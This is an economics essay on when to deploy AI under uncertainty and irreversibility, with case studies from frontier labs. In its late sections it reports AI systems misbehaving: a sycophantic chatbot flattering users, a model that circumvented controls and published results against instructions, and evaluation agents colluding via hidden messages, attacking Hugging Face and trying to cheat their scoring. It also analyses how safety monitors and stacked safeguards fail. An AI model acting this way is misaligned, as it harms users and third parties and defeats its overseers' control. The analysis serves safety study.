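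However, many choices are matters of degree, and the result is less reliable for these. Epstein considered a planner who can turn any share of a tract of farmland into highways. The planner should pave less at first if better information is coming. He also considered a person deciding how much to spend and how much to save while the future return on savings is uncertain. Although spending is irreversible, whether the person should spend less now if they will soon learn more about the return depends on their attitude to risk. They have a reason to save more, because they will be able to invest the money more wisely later. But wiser investment will also make them better off in future, so they can afford to spend more today.

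Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar conflict for substances that may be toxic and whose damage depends on the total amount people have used. They compared two economies that face the same risk, but in only one do people expect scientists to learn more about it. People in that economy have a reason to put off sacrifices until they know whether the sacrifices are necessary, a strategy the paper calls "learn then act". But their future use will depend on what the scientists find, which makes it more variable, and they may want to prepare for this by cutting back now.

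In the cases that have been solved, including one in which damage is either high or low, the prospect of learning more leads to an early cut only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike gambles, and prudence measures how much more they save when the future is riskier. For a utility function *v*, which converts consumption into wellbeing, risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″. In the most commonly used family of utility functions, the condition holds when relative risk aversion is no more than 1. Economists' estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition is not much help in practice.

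In a numerical example by Gollier and colleagues, better information about the danger lowered people's best initial consumption from 10 to 4 when relative risk aversion was 0.5. It fell below 2 if they also could not remove any of the substance later. When relative risk aversion was 2, irreversibility still pushed towards caution but the other effect pushed against it, and better information could raise or lower consumption.

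Later work is somewhat more favourable to the original intuition. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, found that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Gollier and Treich are more sceptical and say that the general advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has a "weak economic basis".

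How much this matters for AI depends on what the developer is deciding. Publishing a model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so Epstein's simple result applies. If holding the weights back is right when little research is under way, it is also right when more research is under way. How many government offices should hand their work to an AI system is a matter of degree, and some of the harm may build up with use. In that case, someone who wants to go slowly needs a better argument than "we will know more later". They may well have one, since none of these results implies that caution is wrong when the expected damage is large.

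### The irreversible costs of delay

Some of the losses from waiting may be permanent, although in the example the developer misses only one period of benefits and can have all the later ones. If waiting to release an AI system delays a cure by a year, patients whom the cure could have saved will die during that year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to estimate how much could be lost through this kind of delay.

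In the model, such deaths belong in *b*, and including them can reverse the answer. If *b* is 2 instead of 1, deploying now is worth 2.28 even if it can't be undone, compared with 1.44 for waiting. Over infinitely many periods, though, the developer should still wait if *η* is more than about a third. Deaths that the system might cause belong in *d* for the same reason. A company that measures *b* by its revenue and *d* by its legal costs would leave out most of both.

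Delay can also permanently close off an opportunity. If this causes a one-off loss on top of the missed benefits, the developer should subtract that loss from the 0.72 expected from waiting. Deploying now is better if the loss exceeds 0.34, the real option value.

In climate policy, too, both acting and waiting can be irreversible. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that governments that postpone action avoid spending money they could never recover, but the warming in the meantime may also be irreversible. Gollier and colleagues mention a related finding by the economist Charles Kolstad that irreversible investment in pollution control makes early precaution less attractive. A society that builds the equipment and then learns that the pollution does little damage cannot instantly turn the equipment back into money.

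There is little evidence about how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, however, people seemed to value the chance to learn very highly. To give up a year in which to learn more, they implicitly wanted compensation of over 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvements, though the survey had only 158 respondents. For AI, the Costa Rican result is a reason to worry at least as much about *b*, *d* and *μ* as about the value of waiting.

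The argument from lost cures also supports some forms of release more strongly than others. If hospitals used a medical model that ran on its developer's computers, patients would get much of the benefit without anyone publishing the weights. The choice is often between a release with a low *η* and one with a high *η*, so it is often possible to avoid the irreversible step and still use the system.

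### Whose option is it?

Opponents of early AI regulation use the same theory to argue that governments should wait before passing laws. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the best response to a new technology is often to wait and see where problems arise, because a rushed law may get things wrong. Regulators have a real option, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. Rinehart also argues that waiting doesn't leave AI ungoverned, because the US government already has over 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, as well as the power to recall products and protect consumers.

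This is a proper use of the theory because laws can be hard to reverse. Legislatures are often slow to repeal them, and companies can't recover what they have spent on compliance. A startup that closed because of a badly written law will probably not reopen when the law changes. Advocates of a new AI law should therefore be able to explain why it is worth passing before more information arrives.

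However, waiting to regulate preserves flexibility only if what companies do in the meantime is reversible. A legislature that waits keeps its option to regulate, but it also leaves developers free to take steps that nobody can undo. If a developer publishes dangerous model weights, the legislature can still pass a law, but the law can't bring back the copies. The option to regulate is then worth less than it was before, even though the legislature's legal powers haven't changed.

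Rinehart also writes that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". That is reasonable if people can still act on what they detect, but if *η* is 1, the information is useful only for decisions about other systems.

The other difficulty is that an AI developer may collect most of the benefit from a release while other people suffer much of the damage. Pindyck's firm owns its option to build and bears the loss itself if the widget price falls. Suppose that in the two-period example the developer receives the whole benefit of 1 but bears only a quarter of the damage. With a harmful system, it then gains 1 and loses 1 each period, so it breaks even. Learning whether the system is harmful has no value to the developer, because it would have no reason to withdraw the system either way. It would deploy at once and expect to gain 1.52, compared with 0.72 from waiting.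 For society as a whole, waiting is still better by 0.34.

A law that makes the developer pay for all the damage would correct this, at least for harms small enough for a company to pay for. Some other laws, such as California's SB 53, which requires risk assessments, make waiting more useful by helping people learn more. The state can repeal the requirement, and if the assessments are honest, people will know more when they have to decide on stricter rules.

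## When only deployment reveals the harm

The two-period example assumed that everyone would know by the second period whether the system was harmful, even if nobody had used it. If people can discover the harm only by using the system, waiting is worth 0.18 and deploying immediately is worth 0.38, so deploying immediately becomes the better choice even if it is irreversible.

The case for delay therefore depends on whether people can learn about a system's harms without deploying it. They can if research or time brings the evidence. But if the evidence comes only from real use, people must deploy the system to learn, and they learn faster when it is used more widely. Two economic models of AI adoption make opposite assumptions about where the evidence comes from, and one supports delay while the other often supports speed.

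### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. After a disaster, every sector still using the new technology suffers damage, and the more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage. With probability *η*, a sector that wants to switch back cannot. For example, schools may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

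At the start nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a constant rate *λ*, so with *λ* = 0.05 it takes 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that there won't be one, and the probability *μ* falls according to

*dμ/dt* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

If *μ* starts at 0.2, it falls to about 0.08 after 20 years without a disaster and to about 0.03 after 40. The equation doesn't include the number of sectors using the technology, so people learn just as quickly if none has adopted it. While they wait for evidence, they lose only the extra output the technology would have produced. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, but they also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

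Let *N* be what a sector would produce in a year with the new technology and *O* what it would produce with the old one. These grow at rates *g* and *h*, society discounts future output at a yearly rate *ρ*, and *d* is the damage as a multiple of *N*. In the simplest version of the model, the sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* [*O*/(*ρ* − *h*) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*)].

The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, *μλη* is the chance per year that a disaster arrives and traps the sector. The bracket is what a trapped sector permanently loses, which is the output it would have had from the old technology plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. The rule for the two-period example had the same form.

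As *μ* falls and the new technology's advantage grows, sectors meet the condition one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. The best path is therefore gradual, typically slow at first and faster only once people are fairly sure there will be no disaster.

To illustrate, Acemoglu and Lensman set *μ* at 20 percent, *η* at one half and the damage at one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

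When the potential damage is large, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Also, when output grows quickly, most of its value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it while a permanent mistake loses a great deal. The formula has the faster-growing technology start earlier, with the first sectors switching after about 9 years instead of 18, but after 30 years only about 14 percent of sectors should be using it, compared with 29 percent for the slower one. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

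The 40- and 60-year estimates are sensitive to the starting point. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies are equally productive at first, so waiting sacrifices almost nothing in the early years. If the new technology were 50 percent more productive from the start and improved by 2.6 percent a year, then under their formula about 12 percent of sectors would switch immediately and all of them within about 29 years. The model also requires the technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, so it can't represent the explosive growth some people expect from AI.

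As in the earlier example, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt AI too soon. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. For instance, a social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation and harms democracy, so it might be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last. A uniform tax across sectors would slow adoption but could not correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors choose freely when to adopt and the others must wait until a set date. They show that some policy of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone, though the regulator must know at least roughly where the damage would be.

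### Learning by deploying

Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog post about an early draft of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper, objected to the whole approach on the grounds that adopting a technology early, especially in selected places, may help people learn about it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this could justify experiments in a few sectors, and leave the question to future work.

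The economist Joshua Gans argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) that learning from real use generally favours faster adoption, particularly if people can reverse it. His January 2024 draft sets out a model with two periods, in which a planner chooses the share *x* of full deployment in each. Benefit and damage are both proportional to *x*. If the system is harmful, the chance that anyone sees the harm in the first period is also *x*, and there are no false alarms.

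Suppose 20 of 100 systems are harmful and the planner deploys each at half scale. This exposes ten of the harmful systems. The other ten are among the 90 systems that showed no sign of harm, so the probability that any one of those 90 is harmful falls from 0.2 to 0.11. Full deployment would have exposed all 20 harmful systems, while none would have been exposed without deployment.

If the planner can always withdraw the system, a first step of size *x* is worth

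*x*(*b* − *μd*) + *δ*[(*b* − *μd*) + *μx*(*d* − *b*)].

The first term is the average gain in the first period. The bracket covers the second period, when the planner goes to full deployment unless the harm has shown itself. With probability *μx* it has, and the planner withdraws the system and saves *d* − *b*. (If the bracket is negative, the planner drops the system and gets zero in the second period.)

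With the same numbers as before (*b* = 1, *d* = 4, *δ* = 0.9 and *μ* = 0.2), the total rises steadily from 0.18 with no deployment to 0.92 with full deployment, so the planner should deploy fully at once. This can be right even when the system is a bad bet in the first period. At *μ* = 0.26, full deployment loses 0.04 on average in the first period, but the planner then knows for certain whether to continue, which makes the second period worth 0.67 in today's terms. Full deployment pays as long as *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*), or about 0.39. (The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would give 0.61, but the plus sign follows from its own objective.)

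The answer changes if nobody can undo the first step. When the harm shows itself, the planner is stuck with the share already deployed and loses *x*(*d* − *b*) in the second period. Including this loss, the first step is worth

(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) + *δμ*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*).

The last term is the value of learning. It multiplies the chance of seeing the harm, *x*, by the share that the planner has not yet committed, 1 − *x*. With no deployment nobody learns anything, and with full deployment people learn everything but can't use it, so in both cases the term is zero. It is largest at one half. The best first step is therefore one half, adjusted up if the system is a good bet on average and down if it is a bad one:

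*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − *μd*)/(2*δμ*(*d* − *b*)).

| Probability of harm, *μ* | Value of no deployment at first | Value of the best partial step | Value of full deployment at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.43 (at 69 percent) | 0.38 |
| 0.26 | 0 | 0.12 (at 47 percent) | −0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0 | −0.07 (at 38 percent) | −0.38 |

At *μ* = 0.26, a planner who could not learn anything would never deploy, but one who can learn still benefits from partial deployment. Out of 100 such systems, about 12 would show harm at 47 percent deployment, and the planner would lose about 1.4 on each in the second period. Only about 14 of the remaining 88 would be harmful, few enough to justify full deployment.

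When *μ* is above roughly 0.286, no first step of any size is worth taking. The draft gives this limit as 0.33 because it omits the comparison between the best partial step and doing nothing. When *μ* is below about 0.15, the planner should deploy fully at once, as in the last section.

A trial can also be too small. At *μ* = 0.26, any first step below about 6 percent is a net loss, because it is so unlikely to expose the harm that the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence of safety. For the same reason, as *μ* rises, the best step is still about 41 percent just below the limit and then drops to zero, rather than shrinking gradually.

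### When learning speeds or slows adoption

Gans compares each case with one in which nobody can learn anything. An optimistic planner is one who would deploy even without learning, because *b* is greater than *μd*. In the example, this means *μ* is below 0.25. Gans calls learning by waiting "lab learning".

| How people learn | If deployment is reversible | If deployment is irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
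| By deploying | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| By waiting | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The example fits this pattern. If deployment is irreversible, the chance to learn by deploying lowers the optimist's first step from 100 to 69 percent and raises the pessimist's from zero to 47 percent. At *μ* = 0.3, however, the pessimist still deploys nothing.

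The table shows whether learning favors deploying or waiting, but the effect may be too small to change the decision. For example, if a year of laboratory research has less than a 37 percent chance of exposing a harmful system, the optimist with *μ* = 0.2 should still deploy immediately.

Laboratory research can be much less thorough than real use and still be the better way to learn about a system, because it doesn't commit anyone to a harmful one. Suppose, again with *μ* = 0.2, that the developer must either study the system for a period or deploy it irreversibly to 69 percent of users. Studying it is better if the research would catch at least 47 percent of harmful systems. At *μ* = 0.26, the research needs to catch only about 22 percent to beat the best partial deployment.

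The two models differ more over which harms matter than over economics. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in use as in the test. They work less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once everybody uses it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the argument in Economic Policy, adds two other examples, the costs of misinformation and whether AI will replace workers.

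OpenAI had to give real customers access to GPT-3 to learn that people would use it to promote dubious medical products, but nobody had to release a model to find the weaknesses in cryptography. Neither always waiting nor always deploying to learn would be right for both cases.

### How much deployment it takes

Environmental economists had a similar argument 40 years earlier. Arrow and Fisher had assumed that evidence about wild land would arrive with time, whatever people did with it. In 1984, *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* (Freeman) and *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (Miller and Lad) independently pointed out that people sometimes have to develop the land to learn what it is worth.

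Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development. An oil company, for instance, may have to drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But they thought the example unusual. In most disputes over wild land, people are unsure about the environmental damage or the benefits of preservation, which they can study without building anything. Botanists can test a plant for medicinal properties while the forest is still standing. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in a review also called *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that people will often learn more if they conserve more, which strengthens the case for waiting.

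Fisher and Hanemann also asked how much development it takes to get the information. Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. In the AI example, this would make a tiny pilot worth almost 0.72, about as much as waiting for free information. Gans assumes that the chance of seeing the harm rises one for one with deployment, which is why his best first steps are so large. Deploying to 69 or even 47 percent of users is too large a step for a pilot meant to limit the harm.

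For many faults, the truth probably lies between these two assumptions. A hypothetical pilot at 1 percent of full deployment might expose 80 percent of harmful systems and raise no false alarms. Even if nobody can undo it, this pilot is worth 0.61 at *μ* = 0.2, compared with 0.43 for the best step in Gans's model. At *μ* = 0.26, the pilot is worth 0.52 and the best step 0.12. The pilot remains worthwhile until *μ* reaches about 0.6. How much a small trial reveals therefore matters far more here than the exact choice of *x*. This also makes sense of the advice in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) to run small-scale experiments rather than pause, while people can still limit the damage.

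Whether a small pilot reveals a fault depends largely on how common the fault is. If a fault occurs once in a thousand conversations, a pilot of 10,000 conversations is almost certain to include it. If it occurs once in a million, the same pilot has only about a 1 percent chance of including it, and doubling the pilot roughly doubles the chance. Gans's assumption is reasonable for rare faults like this one. Other harms might not appear in a small pilot at all, however long it runs, because they come from widespread use. For example, giving a chatbot to one school would not show what happens to the job market when every graduate has relied on one.

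A small pilot can also make up for its size by running longer. In Gans's model, a deployment to 10 percent of users has a 10 percent chance of exposing a harmful system in one period, but a 65 percent chance over ten periods if the chances are independent. *Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) studies a technology that people can't give up once they adopt it, and whose adopters keep producing evidence. Half as many adopters take twice as long to produce the same amount of evidence. Learning raises the best level of adoption when people are pessimistic about the technology and lowers it when they are optimistic, much as in Gans's table.

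Laiho and colleagues also find that people who decide for themselves adopt too slowly, because each would rather wait and learn from others' experience. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt too quickly. These results are compatible because adopters in the first model bear all the harm from a bad technology, while firms in the second impose some of it on others. Real AI users and developers probably bear some of the harm themselves and impose some on others, so it isn't obvious in advance which error is larger.

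### Pilots that teach a firm to use AI

In business, "pilot" can also mean a project that a firm runs to get better at using AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait. A system installed now starts earning immediately but gets only part of the benefit of any later improvement in AI. A firm that waits can install a better system next year, or none. A pilot costs money and earns nothing, but it makes the firm better at using whatever it installs later.

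Suppose a system would earn a firm 1 this year and costs 1.5 to install. Next year's AI is equally likely to be no better or three times as good, and a system installed now will capture a fifth of any improvement. With *δ* = 0.9, installing now is worth 0.58 and waiting is worth 0.68. A pilot that costs 0.2 and makes the firm 50 percent better at using AI is worth 1.15. If the firm instead expects next year's AI to be either two or four times as good as today's, the value of installing now rises by only 0.18, while the value of the pilot rises by 1.35. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay full installation and run a pilot first.

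The ranking of the three choices depends on the numbers. If a system installed now could capture more than about five-sixths of later improvements, the firm in this example should install it now. If the firm learned nothing from the pilot that it could use later, waiting would be better than running the pilot.

Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, reaches a similar conclusion to Gans about starting with a limited trial, but for a different reason. His model includes no dangers and no harm to anyone outside the firm using the AI. That firm learns how to use AI profitably, but not whether it is safe. A successful business pilot should therefore not reduce *μ* by much unless somebody was also looking for harm.

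### When the first sign is the catastrophe

Gans notes that by the time a harm is discovered, the current kind of AI may be so far ahead of the alternatives that switching to a safer design is difficult or impossible, and he recommends funding research on alternatives in advance. But in his model the planner always survives to make the second decision. The harm in the first period is at most *d*, and the planner then either withdraws the system or keeps it despite the harm.

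Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society survives the disaster. In their illustration, half of the sectors using AI switch back and the economy continues to grow. But they got the 20 percent probability by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, about 10 percent, to include less extreme misuses. Part of that probability therefore covers outcomes in which nobody might be left to switch back. Citing the economist Charles Jones, they acknowledge that their way of trading output against damage may not hold for existential risk.

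To see what difference survival makes, let *k* be the probability that a harmful system first reveals itself through a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond. In the reversible version of Gans's model, learning was worth *δμx*(*d* − *b*), the chance of seeing the harm multiplied by what people save by withdrawing the system. Now they can withdraw it only in a fraction 1 − *k* of those cases, so learning is worth

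*δμx*(1 − *k*)(*d* − *b*).

If *k* is 1, this is zero. The sign of harm is just as likely to appear as before, but there is no later decision for it to improve. Better monitoring doesn't help in these cases unless it finds an earlier sign.

The catastrophe also causes a loss *C*, in today's terms, on top of the first period's damage. At *μ* = 0.26, full reversible deployment was worth 0.63. If one in ten harmful systems gives its first sign through a catastrophe, the expected loss is 0.26 × 0.1 × *C*, and deployment stops being worthwhile once *C* exceeds about 24 times the benefit from one period. If *C* is 10,000 times that benefit, deployment is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 4,000 harmful systems fails this way. No pilot could measure a rate that low, and the first such failure anyone observed would already be a catastrophe.

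A smaller deployment reduces the expected loss only if the chance of catastrophe falls with *x*. It may do so when the danger comes from many users each making a small mistake, but not when one agent acting alone is enough to cause the catastrophe. A pilot at 1 percent could then be almost as dangerous as full deployment, while bringing only 1 percent of the benefit.

Learning by waiting is still valuable here because researchers may find the harm before the system causes it. This works only if they can study the system safely, and evaluations are not always safe. The attack on Hugging Face began during one.

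People can still learn from deployment if harmful systems usually fail in small ways first. A developer that releases weaker systems before stronger ones is relying on this.

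## The developers' case, and what deployment has shown so far

In its March 2025 post on safety and alignment, OpenAI explained why it expects weaker systems to teach it how to make stronger ones safe. Its argument has five premises:

1. AI progress is continuous, and the first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.
2. Developers can therefore learn how to make the next system safe from the current one.
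3. Real use reveals dangers that laboratory tests miss.
4. Society needs time to adapt to AI, and gradual release provides it.
5. Deployment brings people the benefits of AI sooner.

Getting benefits sooner is a reason to deploy even if nobody learns anything, and in the earlier examples these benefits are part of *b*. Real use changes *μ*, the probability that the system is harmful, and continuity lets a developer apply what it has learned to the next model. However, none of the five premises concerns *η*, the probability that nobody can undo a release, and the argument works only if *η* is low.

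OpenAI partly addresses this elsewhere in the post. It accepts that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits. In that case, it might test the models in secure settings, release them only to trusted users, or release technologies that an AI has developed without releasing the AI. Getting benefits earlier therefore doesn't always require deploying the AI. For example, patients could take a drug that an AI had designed without anyone outside the company using the AI.

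Continuity also helps less than it seems to, because the danger can rise steeply while abilities grow smoothly. If each attempt to get round a restriction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a model that stops after 10 attempts succeeds about 1 percent of the time, and one that makes 1,000 attempts succeeds 63 percent of the time. A developer that went straight from the first model to the second would have had almost no warning. If it had also released models that made 30, 100 and 300 attempts, it would have seen success rates of 3, 10 and 26 percent. Continuous progress therefore gives warning only if the developer also takes small steps and measures the right thing at each one.

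### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a different main reason for deploying. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's strategy a "race to the top" in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly, and that it can do this far more effectively if its own models are among the best. This argument would justify deployment even if Anthropic learned nothing from it, provided that other companies follow its example.

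Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model. One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended that change as necessary for flexibility.

When Anthropic assesses its own models, though, it reasons much as OpenAI does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think the current ones are unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment (aims that conflict with what people want). One limitation it lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, a distinction that OpenAI's five premises leave out. Anthropic concluded that its safeguards were likely to prevent both kinds of catastrophic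 harm from internal use.

Google DeepMind relies on continuity too. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues there assume that general AI abilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually. They add that progress could still be very fast in calendar time, because AI may speed up AI research. Continuity in this sense doesn't guarantee that people will have time to respond. Google also joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

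Amodei agrees with OpenAI that society needs time to adapt, but he is less confident that it has enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes political institutions as very slow, and writes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Gradual release gives people more warning than a sudden launch after years of secrecy, but a legislature that takes three years to pass a law may still be too slow. People can also start adapting without a release. For instance, Anthropic and OpenAI warned the US government about the weaknesses in cryptography and kept the methods secret.

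### The objections of Brundage and Mowshowitz

According to Nolan, Miles Brundage denied that OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was based on a belief in sudden jumps, and he added that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution at the time.

GPT-2 did little harm, but this doesn't show that caution was a mistake. If a model has a 10 percent chance of doing serious damage, a developer that holds it back will look overcautious nine times out of ten.

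Brundage's larger worry was that OpenAI would put the burden of proof on those who warn of danger. The first worked example shows why demanding overwhelming evidence would set the standard too high. After an alarm, the system in that example was still slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful, yet full use would have lost an average of 18 a year. With those numbers, full use stops being worthwhile once the probability that the system is harmful passes one in six. If nobody could undo the release, the developer should stop at an even lower probability.

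In OpenAI's defence, the same post says that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize" and describes work on safeguards for dangers not yet observed in real use. This answers the charge that the company ignores early signs, but it doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is mixed.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI was engaged in "reckless experimenting on the public", which he thought no other industry could get away with. Drug companies do experiment on people, but they ask participants for consent and show regulators the results. Chatbot users, and the people they deal with, mostly haven't agreed to take part in an experiment.

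In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions. But he thinks it is worthwhile only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop. He also suspects that OpenAI deploys mainly for business reasons, and that the safety case supports the same choice more or less by coincidence.

His main disagreement is about continuity. He thinks several OpenAI models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, may already have been what he calls phase changes, which made new things possible and could have brought new dangers. He expects the most important phase changes to come later, when a model becomes capable enough to defeat the existing safety methods just as the consequences of failure become much worse. He argues that anyone who waits for serious effects before responding to exponential growth will respond too late.

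One reply is that people coped with all the changes he lists. More recent measurements also give OpenAI some support. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. However, the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities, so METR also relied on a little information from Anthropic. A model whose overall ability is on trend can also still be the first to defeat a particular safeguard.

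Mowshowitz also doubts OpenAI's policy of "defense in depth", stacking safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose each of four safeguards misses one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets through, but if the skill that defeats one also defeats the rest, one in ten does. Mowshowitz thinks the second figure is closer to the truth for a very capable model whose alignment training has failed, though he accepts that extra safeguards help with ordinary misuse and odd accidents.

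Finally, he thinks OpenAI overlooks how a release affects everyone else. In his view, ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of investment in language models and turned OpenAI into a product company. If he is right, a release meant to give society time to adapt can leave it with less time. OpenAI could answer that people would have discovered the value of language models soon anyway, but then its release can't have given them much extra time either.

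### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT became sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users had seen it support delusions and destructive ideas. Their complaints spread quickly, and OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

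OpenAI had tested the update before launch, including on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable results, which it later admitted was the wrong decision.

This case supports the premise that real use reveals problems that tests miss. But the small trial missed the problem, and a larger one might have too, because people often enjoy flattery and their approval was poor evidence that the model was good for them. The expert testers came closer to finding the problem before launch. A pilot exposes a fault only if somebody looks for it and takes the first signs seriously.

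OpenAI could repair the model quickly because it ran on the company's own computers, but the rollback did not help anyone who had already left a job or stopped taking a medicine because the chatbot encouraged it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a million of them had done something like this, 500 people would have been affected.

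### The model that kept trying

OpenAI's long-running model, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was a harder case. OpenAI paused the model and later restored it for some staff. According to OpenAI, earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it and got past some of OpenAI's controls. The persistence that made the model useful for mathematics also made it harder to contain, much as in the example of the 1,000 attempts.

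Before restoring access, OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to do better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, since steps that each look harmless can together lead to an unacceptable result. When staff recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, the company had seen no serious circumvention.

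These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI itself, and the model didn't necessarily misbehave in the same way when staff recreated a situation. The monitor's records also wouldn't include any serious breach it missed.

One effect of the trial could not be reversed. OpenAI had given the model a public challenge, which was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only on the company's internal Slack. The challenge's rules required participants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed those rules instead and published a new training technique there.

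OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, and the record fell to 2,890 steps. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found and used the technique while another company was evaluating the model on the same challenge.

This did no harm, because the technique only made training more efficient, but the company could not have retrieved a dangerous idea any more easily. It could pause the model at any time, so *η* was low for the model. Once others had read the published technique, though, its *η* was effectively 1, and keeping the number of users small did not limit how far the model's results could spread.

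### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, its investigators connected the attack on Hugging Face to agents in one of the company's evaluations. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, and for those tests it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out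 how they were scored so that they could cheat. They had misunderstood the scoring, and they gained nothing from the attack.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins on 12 May, when an agent left a message for others during training. An internal team noticed messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not know how significant this was. An alert on 27 June did not stop the evaluation either. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, security staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

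The repair in early July fixed the service but did not change the agents' behaviour, and within days the agents had undone its benefit. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating in similar ways, so the behaviour had a cause that rebuilding the service could not remove.

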